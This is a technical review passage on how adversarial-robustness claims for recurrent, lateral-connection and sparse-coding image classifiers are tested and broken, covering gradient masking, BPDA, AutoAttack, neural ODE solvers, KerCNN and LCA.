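SODEF, the settling layer that later attacks showed did not help, has a similar design. Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) reason in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* that a slightly perturbed input converges to the same solution as the clean one. This holds only if both start on the same side of the boundary between two resting points, and earlier layers can amplify a small change in the pixels enough to cross that boundary.

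When differentiating through a loop gives useless gradients, an attacker can avoid differentiating through it. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its purifier, and dismissed an attack through the unrolled purifier because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which doesn't need the purifier's gradients, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

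They also propose reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient can be computed without it. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest one its generator can produce, this method found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. These would defeat the defence if it always found the nearest output exactly, but in practice it only approximates that output, and it altered the images enough to spoil the attack. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images, so this was the defence they broke only partially.

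### A loss that goes flat

Gradients can also vanish at the very end, in the loss. Most attacks maximise cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct category y. If z stands for the scores, its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong categories i.

When the correct score leads all others by 110, the wrong categories have probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. It also stores p_y as exactly 1, so every term in the gradient becomes zero. Multiplying all scores by a large constant can produce such leads without changing any answers. A recurrent network in which the leading category keeps suppressing the others could produce them too.

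Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found hidden gradients in published defences. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.30% clean accuracy and kept 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under a set of different attacks. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. Another network's accuracy was 89.48% when the attack used cross-entropy loss and 0% when it used a different loss.

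That second loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The numerator is the lead the attacker has to eliminate. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner (CW) uses only this lead. The denominator in DLR cancels any rescaling of the scores.

### Searching without gradients, and attacking a copy

*Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, describes an attack that uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image by about the maximum amount allowed, and keeps the change if the output scores move toward a wrong answer. Croce and Hein tested it on a network in which units compete and only the most active stay on. The network's published accuracy under attack was 52.4%. The two gradient-based APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square reduced it to 20.44%.

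Square still needs informative scores from the classifier. Croce and colleagues re-examined nine test-time defences, one of which shifts each image to make the classifier more confident in its existing answer. This flattens the scores almost everywhere, which hampers both Square and PGD. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, which needs only the predicted category. RayS was equally effective with and without the defence, so the published gain in robustness was an artefact.

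Transfer is another way around masking. The surrogate can be an unrelated network, but a copy of the defence without the part that hides the gradients often works better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used such a copy to attack a classifier that takes noisy versions of an image at several resolutions. The classifier combines predictions from several layers with a rule called CrossMax, which discards the most extreme ones. In the copy, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average. The table gives accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. From the fourth row onwards, each row adds to the attack above it.

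| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With EoT | 27.5% |
| With more averaging, tuned steps and a CW-type loss | 11.3% |

The defence had seemed credible partly because unlimited attacks on it produced recognisable pictures of the target category, as they do on adversarially trained networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients and analogies with human vision are not trustworthy evidence of robustness. Their own first version mistakenly allowed perturbations up to ten times the budget. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

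### What AutoAttack tests

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch the more common of these failures without any tuning. Its standard version runs four attacks:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. APGD halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best perturbation so far.
2. APGD with a version of DLR that aims at one wrong category at a time, for the nine highest-scoring ones.
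3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target categories.
4. Square, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This test gave a lower accuracy than reported for all but one of 49 published models without randomness, and the drop was more than ten points for 13 of them.

The "rand" version contains only two attacks, APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR, and each averages 20 gradients per step. FAB is unsuitable for noisy classifiers because it stops at the boundary between categories, where the network may well classify the same image correctly on the next run. A noisy network's "standard" score therefore comes from attacks that don't average gradients, and its "rand" score doesn't include a gradient-free attack.

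Twenty runs may also be too few. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack kept improving consistently until it averaged about 100 runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run, so one unlucky misclassification can end the search on an image that the network usually classifies correctly. Neither version replaces BPDA, because both differentiate the network as its designers wrote it.

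### Warning signs and a defence that showed none

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. This happened in the original tests of self-supervised purification.
- A transfer or black-box attack, which uses no gradients of the target network, beats a white-box attack. Transferred images reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
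- An attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 0% accuracy. With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another category.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not help the attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a case in which APGD did not consistently improve as the budget grew. Two other classifiers in the same study, trained on voting data, had gradients of exactly zero because of rounding.

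Each sign shows that the attack missed something, since the stronger attack could have copied the weaker one's result. The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence that the attack missed nothing. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers treated it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight examples, including one on spiking networks.

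Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds noise of learned strength to a network's weights or activity during training and use. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. They trained all the networks adversarially, with or without the noise. The attack was ten-step PGD with five restarts, and EoT averaged 25 runs for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. These are the results for noise in the weights with one strength per layer.

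| Network | Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In every row, the noisy network seems more robust than the plain one until the attacker averages out the noise, and then it is less robust. The other forms of noise they tested gave the same pattern under PGD. The noise may have caused this by also weakening the attacks used in training, as happened with thermometer encoding. The noisy networks did have higher clean accuracy, by almost four points for ResNet-50 at 4/255.

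Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EoT to the checklist, but say that even this may not catch everything. For example, EoT would make no difference to the jagged loss of a deterministic recurrent network, so the test would miss it. Zhang and colleagues applied two more direct checks. They plotted the loss around an image and found that its sharp spikes became much smoother once they fixed the random numbers. They also retrained the last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial image nearby, but the defence's original attack found only 60% of these adversarial images. Both checks would also suit the oscillator networks discussed later.

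### A stabilised network and its solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a network that looked robust and then identified why it looked that way. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a layer that specifies how fast activity changes, and a numerical solver computes the final activity. This makes it a recurrent computation in continuous time. In this network, the image only sets the initial state.

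Each block has two groups of units, x and z:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz), dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

Here σ is a strictly increasing activation function and γ is a small damping factor. The first group drives the second through the weights W, and the second feeds back to the first through the same weights with the sign reversed. Without σ and damping, the activity would only rotate, so a perturbation could neither grow nor shrink.

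Huang and colleagues present a proof that the block is stable, meaning that a small enough change in the initial state keeps the later change as small as desired. An attack budget of 8/255 may not be small enough, so this stability does not guarantee robustness. The proof also assumes that the damping γ is positive, but the experiments set it to zero by default.

They built SONet, a full network of such blocks, and SOBlock, a ten-layer residual network in which a stabilised block replaces only the first layer. Neither had adversarial training. The solver was DOPRI5, which adjusts its step size as it runs. At each step, it computes two estimates of the next state. If they differ by more than a tolerance, here 0.1, it repeats the step with a smaller size.

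The comparison network was an ordinary ten-layer residual network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

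With PGD alone, SOBlock seems to beat adversarial training in both clean and robust accuracy, even after 1,000 steps, but the CW attack broke it completely. The second warning sign comes from SPSA, which estimates a direction from the scores of randomly altered images, without access to the gradient. SPSA is a weak attack on the TRADES network, where it leaves 66% accuracy, but it did far more damage to SOBlock than PGD did. SONet's 37-point drop between 20 and 1,000 PGD steps was also suspicious, since the TRADES network lost only half a point.

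Huang and colleagues changed the solver to find the cause. They used a larger residual network as the base for SOBlock and tested a neural ODE without the stabilising weights.

| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
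| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler, fixed steps | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

The stabilised block, SOBlock, gave no protection when the solver used fixed steps. Even the ordinary neural ODE appeared partly robust with adaptive steps, and two other adaptive solvers also made SOBlock look robust.

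Huang and colleagues attribute this to the solver, which changes its step sizes as PGD alters the image. In an ordinary neural ODE with tolerance 0.1, the first step covered 0.262 of the interval after one PGD iteration and 0.244 after 1,000. With tolerance 0.001, the first step shrank only from 0.097 to 0.094. They argue that these shifts disturb the gradient, and do so more when the tolerance is loose.

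The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. SOBlock still had 46.20% accuracy after 1,000 steps when the tolerance was tightened a hundredfold, and with the other adaptive solvers accuracy did not fall steadily as the tolerance tightened. The networks were also trained separately with each solver, so their weights differ. CW, which reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, also relies on gradients through the same adaptive solver. Its main advantage over PGD is a different loss, so a flat cross-entropy may have caused part of PGD's failure. Attacking the DOPRI5 network with gradients from a fixed-step solver would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the adversarial images that CW found refute SOBlock's apparent robustness.

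## Learned lateral connections

The simplest way to make a convolutional network recurrent is to connect the units within a layer. These designs differ mainly in how they set the lateral weights. Some learn them by backpropagation, some calculate them from how often units are active together, and one derives them from the network's ordinary filters. Several papers cite adversarial examples as a reason for adding such connections, but many of the experiments measure accuracy on clean or noisy images instead.

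### Weights learned by backpropagation

Ming Liang and Xiaolin Hu introduced the standard design in 2015, and Courtney Spoerer and colleagues studied it systematically in 2017. The design uses the lateral update from the introduction. Backpropagation through the unrolled steps trains the ordinary and lateral filters together, with no preset rule for which units should excite or inhibit each other.

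Spoerer and colleagues trained and tested their networks on cluttered digits, and the recurrent ones did significantly better than purely feedforward ones. However, a network without adversarial training is not exposed to attacks until it is tested. Montobbio, Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues (2019), in *KerCNNs*, trained networks of this type on clean images only and then degraded the test images. They shrank some of the ordinary filters to offset the extra lateral weights, so the recurrent and feedforward networks had the same number of parameters. In most of these tests, the learned lateral connections did not improve performance.

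Park, Zhang and Choe (2025) built two small networks in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*. The first has nearly the same loop as the standard design. Running the loop five times raised accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 images from 49.95% to 58.62% without adding weights, and fewer units stayed active with each pass.

The second network has two sets of lateral filters, and a penalty during training pushes one set towards positive weights and the other towards negative ones:

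output = tanh(E ∗ a) + tanh(I ∗ a) + a

Here a is the layer's ordinary activity, E holds the mostly excitatory weights, and I holds the mostly inhibitory ones. The network applies this rule once, so it has lateral connections but no loop. The best version of the penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.80% to 53.52%. All these figures are for clean images. Park and colleagues did not test either network with noise or attacks, and they do not claim that separating excitation from inhibition makes a network robust.

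### Weights set from activity statistics

Hu and Mihalas (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields*, start with an ordinary trained network and freeze its weights. They then show it the training images again, without labels, and record which units tend to be active together. The lateral weight between units j and k is

W = ⟨cⱼcₖ⟩ / (⟨cⱼ⟩⟨cₖ⟩) − 1

where c is a unit's ordinary response and the angle brackets denote an average over images. If two units have an average response of 0.2 each and their product averages 0.06, the weight is 0.06/0.04 − 1 = 0.5. Units that are active together more often than chance excite each other, and units that are active together less often inhibit each other. The lateral input then scales each response:

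fⱼ = cⱼ (1 + α Σₖ W cₖ)

The constant α sets the strength of the lateral connections. The resulting network is called CNNEx.

Hu and Mihalas note that changing a single pixel can fool some networks, and suggest that recurrent connections may give the brain some immunity to such attacks. They test only random noise, which they describe as a "random, non-targeted adversarial attack", and leave adversarial images to future work. On MNIST digits with half the pixels replaced by black or white, the lateral connections raised accuracy from 46.94% to 63.30%. On CIFAR-10, the connections raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points under noise and lowered it by about as much on clean images. The CIFAR-10 gain disappeared when the networks were also trained with weight decay and dropout, two standard techniques against overfitting.

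In *Contextual Integration in Cortical and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Iyer, Hu and Mihalas (2020) derive the same weights from Bayes' rule. Each unit estimates the probability that its feature is present, and the surrounding units supply further evidence. If the image is corrupted at one spot, the surroundings can make up for the missing information. The classification experiments again use only noisy MNIST digits, and the results are almost the same. Replacing the calculated weights with equal ones removed the benefit, so the benefit comes from the statistics used to calculate the weights. Iyer, Hu and Mihalas also leave adversarial images to future experiments.

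The benefit may not carry over to attacks, because the derivation treats the evidence from different places as independent. That is reasonable for random noise, but an attacker chooses all the pixel changes together and can make the surroundings support the same wrong feature as the centre. The lateral connections would then strengthen the false evidence. Neither paper tested this, although the test would have been easy. The formula for fⱼ uses only the ordinary responses, so the lateral computation runs once and an attacker has no loop to unroll.

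### One update rule in detail

KerCNN, the design that Montobbio and colleagues propose, takes its lateral weights from the network's own filters. The calculation has three stages:

1. Slide each pair of filters in a layer over each other and measure their overlap at every offset. Similar filters have a large overlap.
2. Pass each overlap through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a positive number between 0 and 1.
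3. Normalise these numbers so that the weights into each unit add up to one.

The result is a lateral kernel K with no parameters of its own. The first step of the layer is an ordinary convolution with its activation function, and every later step is

hₜ = ½ (K ∗ hₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₁)

Because the weights are positive and add up to one, K ∗ h is a weighted average of the activity around each unit. The update moves the unit halfway towards that average.

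Suppose five units in a row follow a contour whose middle is hidden, so their activities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Let the weights be ¼ for each neighbour and ½ for the unit itself. The weighted average at the middle unit is 0.5, and the update raises its activity from 0 to 0.25. A second update raises it to 0.41. The gap gradually fills in, which is what Montobbio and colleagues designed the connections to do.

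The same rule applies to changes caused by an attack. If they alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 from one unit to the next, their weighted average is zero, and each update halves them. If they are +0.1 everywhere, the average is also +0.1, and the update leaves them unchanged. The connections therefore dampen fine-grained changes in activity but preserve smooth ones, which a white-box attacker can look for.

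An update cannot increase the largest change in activity, but the whole network can still be unstable, because training adapts the next layer to the smoothed activity and that layer's filters can amplify the remaining differences. The rule also has no activation function after the first step, so any fixed number of updates is equivalent to a single smoothing filter. Gradients pass easily through such a filter, so a strong attack on KerCNN would be straightforward.

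### What the KerCNN attack measured

Montobbio and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

FGSM computes the gradient once, on the clean image, and moves every pixel value by the full budget. If the loss peaks at a change of 3/255 and then falls, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 overshoots the peak. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can reverse direction.

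The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a small network with two convolutional layers. A layer with one step has no lateral update.

| ε | Ordinary network | Best KerCNN | Steps in layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.64% | 75.57% | 2 and 1 |
| 0.005 | 42.9% | 51.25% | 2 and 3 |
| 0.01 | 21.80% | 35.55% | 3 and 4 |
| 0.015 | 10.83% | 25.58% | 4 and 4 |
| 0.02 | 5.32% | 18.66% | 4 and 4 |
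| 0.025 | 2.86% | 13.53% | 4 and 4 |

The gain reaches almost 15 points, and clean accuracy hardly changes. But each row shows the step counts that worked best at that attack strength, and a deployed network would have to use one setting without knowing the attack. Montobbio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and note that two or three steps in each layer beat the ordinary network in almost all their tests. Even with the best setting, accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing once ε reaches 0.025, which is about 6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

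The connections also don't seem to work as their designers intended. On CIFAR-10, they improved accuracy on partly hidden images by at most 1.5 points, so filling in contours can hardly explain a gain ten times as large under FGSM. Smoothing is a more likely cause, since it weakens the fine-grained part of a perturbation. An attack with more steps could produce perturbations without that part.

FGSM on MNIST was also the only test in which the standard design's learned connections sometimes did better than KerCNN. This happened only for ε above 0.2, where the ordinary network's accuracy was already close to chance.

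### A repeated convolution under AutoAttack

Miyato and colleagues ran a much harder test of repetition with shared weights, as a control for their oscillator network. They replaced each of the network's three blocks with one that applies an ordinary convolution several times with the same weights, and left the filter sizes, number of channels and learning rate unchanged. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial images.

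It reached 93.46% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. ResNet-18 had 94.41% and 0.00%.

AutoAttack found an adversarial image for every test image that the network had classified correctly. This result is conclusive because no better attack could lower a score of zero. Running the same weights several times therefore did not make this network robust or hide its gradients. The deep equilibrium model that Yang and colleagues trained without adversarial images also fell to 0%, so many repetitions are not enough either.

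The control also shows that resistance to attacks differs from resistance to other image damage. It correctly classified 83.6% of images with severe noise, blur and similar corruptions, compared with 81.5% for ResNet-18. Tests on corrupted images alone would have suggested a small benefit from recurrence.

The result is weaker evidence about lateral connections in general. Miyato and colleagues describe the control as similar to a residual network with repeated layers, so it differs in detail from the networks of Spoerer and colleagues. The control's weights were free to take any values, whereas KerCNN forces its lateral connections to average and CNNEx ties them to the statistics of the training images, and these constraints could affect robustness. Almost every network without adversarial training also scores about zero at 8/255, so a test at that budget cannot detect a small advantage.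 A repeated convolution might still do better than a feedforward network at 1/255, and KerCNN's gains under FGSM are a reason to test this.

### The ring model and the filtering argument

In *State-dependent filtering as a mechanism toward visual robustness*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect more from lateral connections. They argue that a robust visual system should respond to meaningful changes, such as a rotated edge, and suppress meaningless ones, and that lateral connections can do this selectively, depending on which neurons are active.

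They study a model of the primary visual cortex in which neurons sit on a ring, ordered by the edge orientation they prefer. Excitatory neurons (E) and inhibitory neurons (I) influence their neighbours with a strength that falls off with distance:

r_E = g(input_E + k_EE ∗ r_E − k_EI ∗ r_I)
r_I = g(input_I + k_IE ∗ r_E)

The r's are firing rates, the k's are lateral connections, and g replaces negative values with zero. The filtering depends on the network's state because silent neurons do not respond to small changes in their input, so the set of active neurons determines how the network responds to a perturbation.

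When all neurons are active, the equations have a simple solution. A wave-shaped change in the input around the ring produces a wave of the same shape in the excitatory response, multiplied by

gain = 1 / (1 − e + i)

where e is the strength of the excitatory loop for waves of that length and i the strength of the loop through the inhibitory neurons. Suppose that e = 1 and i = 1.5 for the broadest waves. The gain is then 0.67, so the network weakens them. For shorter waves both loops lose strength, and with e = 0.33 and i = 0.17 the gain is 1.2. For the shortest waves both are close to zero and the gain is 1. The network thus favours waves of a certain length, but it passes the finest ripples almost unchanged.

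Yan and colleagues put a bank of oriented filters in front of the ring to connect it to images. They then searched for the image change, of a fixed size, that most altered the excitatory response. Depending on the lateral connections, the most effective change altered the contrast of a striped test pattern, rotated it slightly or stretched it. Random noise had far less effect. They conclude that lateral connections could make a system resilient even to adversarial inputs, without adversarial training.

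This search optimises a perturbation against the recurrent model, and Yan and colleagues note that the mathematics matches that of an adversarial attack. But the model has no classifier, and the search maximises the change in neural activity rather than the chance of a wrong answer, so it cannot measure robust accuracy. The calculation also holds the set of active neurons fixed, which is accurate only for very small perturbations.

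The comparison with noise is also weak evidence. An attacker would never choose random noise, because the search had already found changes with a much larger effect. When Yan and colleagues switched off the lateral connections, changes in contrast and stretching still had more effect than noise, presumably because the oriented filters respond poorly to noise. The lateral connections only determined which of these structured changes had the largest effect.

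### A spiking network tested with one to four steps

Chen, Huang and Han (2026), in *A Highly Robust Spiking Recurrent Neural Network Model Inspired by Biological Vision*, report large gains under attack. Their network starts with filters modelled on cells in the primary visual cortex. The next three stages, named after later visual areas, each run three times and feed their output back into themselves. All units communicate by spikes.

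The baseline is a spiking version of VGG16, a standard feedforward network. The main results come from FGSM attacks at 8/255, with gradients computed from the units' average spike rates. The table gives the recurrent network's accuracy gain over VGG16 in percentage points, and the accuracy it lost on clean images. For the last two columns, both networks had adversarial training with FGSM at 2/255.

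| Dataset | Gain under FGSM | Loss on clean images | Gain, adversarially trained | Loss on clean images, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 31.6 | 1.89 | 20.64 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.11 | 4.42 | 8.79 | 8.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.99 | 15.82 | 6.89 | 8.18 |

On CIFAR-10, the new architecture reached 40.23% accuracy under FGSM without adversarial training, 22.11 points above the ordinary network's 18.12%. This would be remarkable under a strong attack, but the ordinary network's accuracy suggests that FGSM missed many adversarial images. Adversarial training, even at a quarter of the test budget, raised the ordinary network to 46.82%, more than the new architecture achieved without it.

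Chen and colleagues also used PGD, but with only four steps of 2/255. Starting from the clean image, a pixel value reaches the limit of 8/255 only if all four steps go in the same direction. If one step goes the opposite way, the value ends only 4/255 from its starting point. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* uses ten steps, which at this budget would also be 2/255 each, so a value can still reach the limit if three steps go the opposite way.

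On SVHN, the recurrent network's lead over VGG16 was 31.6 points under FGSM and 43.15 under PGD, so the stronger attack lowered VGG16's accuracy by 11.55 points more than the recurrent network's. Real robustness would produce this pattern, but so would gradients that become less useful to the attack as they pass through the recurrent loops. Four PGD steps are too few to tell which explanation is right.

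Because the units spike, the result also depends on the surrogate gradient the attack uses at each threshold. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a surrogate gradient that adapts to each neuron's membrane potential. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* evaluates its networks using several surrogate gradients with both versions of APGD, and also uses the Square attack. A test of that kind would be much more informative about the recurrent spiking network's robustness than FGSM is.

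Even if the gains persisted under strong attacks, the recurrent stages alone would not explain them. Chen and colleagues tested the cortical filters and the recurrent stages separately and together on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under FGSM rose substantially only when the network had both.

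## Lateral competition and sparse codes

Units with similar filters excite each other in KerCNN but inhibit each other in the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). The inhibition is proportional to the similarity of the filters, so the unit that best matches a feature suppresses its near-duplicates. This produces a sparse code, in which a few active units describe the image and the rest are silent. Christopher Rozell and colleagues introduced LCA in 2008 as a biologically plausible way to compute such codes, and later researchers put it in front of classifiers to protect them from attacks.

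### The locally competitive algorithm

Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values, Φₖ the filter of unit k and aₖ the unit's activity. Adding up the filters, each multiplied by its unit's activity, gives a reconstruction of the image, written Φa. LCA looks for the non-negative activities that minimise

E = ½ ‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σₖ aₖ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate code.

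Each unit has a membrane potential uₖ, which changes over time:

τ · duₖ/dt = bₖ − uₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙ aₙ, summed over all other units n.

The input drive bₖ = Φₖ · x measures how well the filter matches the image, Gₖₙ = Φₖ · Φₙ measures how much two filters overlap, and τ sets how fast the potentials change. A unit whose potential uₖ is at or below λ is silent and inhibits no other unit. Above λ, its activity is uₖ − λ.

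The filters determine the lateral weights, so the weights need no separate training. The filters learn without labels. Once the units have settled on an image, each active unit's filter moves slightly towards the part of the image that the reconstruction missed.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and two units have the filters Φ₁ = (1, 0) and Φ₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which overlap by 0.8. The threshold λ is 0.1. The image x = (1, 0) matches the first filter exactly and produces input drives of 1 and 0.8. An ordinary layer with the same threshold would respond with 0.9 and 0.7. These activities give the reconstruction (1.46, 0.42), which is far too bright because both units account for the same light.

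In LCA the two units compete. If each step moves the potentials halfway to the values given by the equation, the activities change as follows.

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Settled | 0.90 | 0 |

Unit 2 becomes inactive at step 21. Unit 1 now inhibits it by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves it with a potential of 0.08, just under the threshold. The reconstruction is (0.9, 0).

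### How inhibition bends a unit's response

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, argue from geometry that this competition protects a classifier. A unit's iso-response surface is the set of all images that produce the same response in it. For an ordinary unit this surface is flat, because changing the image at right angles to the unit's filter doesn't change the response. In the example, if unit 1 were an ordinary unit, raising the second pixel to 0.3 would leave its response at 0.9.

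Under LCA, the same change raises unit 2's input drive to 0.98. Unit 2 becomes active and inhibits unit 1, whose activity drops to 0.54. To bring unit 1 back to 0.9, the image would need more of the first filter, so the surface bends outwards, away from the origin. Paiton and colleagues measured this bending in LCA networks trained on patches of natural images. They sampled 100 units per network and probed each in 600 planes, which took 54 million images. The surface bent outwards in nearly all the planes that contained another unit's filter, and it bent more in networks with more units.

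The gradient of a unit's response is at right angles to its iso-response surface, so the bend changes the direction of an attack. Suppose an attacker starts from the image (1, 0.3) and wants to raise unit 1's response. With an ordinary layer, the gradient is (1, 0), and the attack moves parallel to the first filter without getting closer to it. With LCA, the gradient is (1, −1.33), so the attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which brings the image closer to the first filter. Once the second pixel has fallen to 0.033, unit 2 is silent and the attack continues parallel to the first filter. Paiton and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to add something that resembles the features they want the network to detect, which makes the perturbation meaningful to a person.

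As Paiton and colleagues acknowledge, this argument concerns the direction of the perturbation, not its size. In the example, competition even lets a smaller perturbation succeed. The LCA gradient has a length of 1.67, compared with 1 for the ordinary unit, so raising unit 1 by 0.1 takes an image change of length 0.06 instead of 0.1. Also, a filter usually represents an edge or a pen stroke, and a perturbation made of edges need not look like a different object. Paiton and colleagues expected a single LCA layer to help less with deeper classifiers and more complicated images.

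### Distances instead of accuracies

The experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale and cropped to 28 × 28 pixels. The LCA networks had one LCA layer followed by a one- or two-layer classifier. The comparison networks had an ordinary first layer and the same number of trainable weights.

The attack picked a wrong category at random and changed each pixel value by 0.005 per step to raise the network's confidence in that category. It had no perturbation budget and stopped when that confidence reached 90%. Paiton and colleagues report that it always reached this level, usually well before the limit of 500 steps. They measured robustness as the mean squared difference between the original and final images across 10,000 test images.

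In all but one comparison, fooling the network with LCA took a larger average perturbation than fooling the one without it. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with the deeper classifier. On MNIST, the attacked digits often looked like the target digit, as the theory predicts, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbations had no recognisable relation to the target category. LCA did not reduce clean accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one to five points, for example from 61% to 56% for the smallest pair of networks.

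These distances are hard to interpret because the attack did not look for the smallest successful perturbation. If gradients through the LCA layer are less accurate, the attack takes a longer path to 90% confidence, and the extra distance counts as robustness. To guard against this, Paiton and colleagues monitored the gradients, matched the networks so that 90% confidence meant about the same in each, and repeated the test with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that penalises large perturbations. The LCA network kept its advantage, which makes hidden gradients a less likely explanation, but they ran this check only on MNIST with the smallest networks. Since they did not measure accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, the gain can't be compared with that from adversarial training at 8/255.

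### LCANets and the first full white-box attack

Most other sparse-coding defences had been tested against much weaker attacks, which used little or no knowledge of the sparse layer, according to Teti's presentation of *LCANets*. These defences encoded the image, rebuilt it from the sparse code and passed the result to an ordinary convolutional network. An attack computed on that network alone is a transfer attack, and rebuilding the image removes any part of the perturbation that the sparse layer's filters cannot express. An attacker who knows the filters can avoid this loss by using only changes that they can express.

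In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first attacks with full knowledge of a sparse-coding layer in a convolutional network. An LCANet is a residual network with LCA as its first layer, which passes the sparse code directly to the next layer without reconstructing the image. The comparison included an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and VOneResNet50, which begins with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. The task was to recognise human actions in video clips from UCF-101.

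The LCANet was competitive with the other networks against a black-box attack, which queries the network to estimate a useful direction for perturbing the input, but it was not robust to PGD with full access to the network. Teti and colleagues conclude that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks".

*WARP-LCA* (2024), a paper about speeding up the locally competitive algorithm, credits Teti and colleagues with "state-of-the-art robustness to common corruptions and adversarial attacks", but their presentation claims state-of-the-art robustness only for corruptions and noise.

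### Gradients through the competition

A full white-box attack on LCA has to account for the inhibition between units. If each step moves the potentials a fraction η of the way, and all filters have length one, the update is

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) uₜ + η (Φᵀx − (G − I) aₜ)

where I is the identity matrix. The image enters at every step, so the gradient is the sum over time steps that applies to any unrolled network. The two Jacobians are

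B = ηΦᵀ and Aₜ = (1 − η) I − η (G − I) Dₜ

where Dₜ has a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit and a 0 for each silent one.

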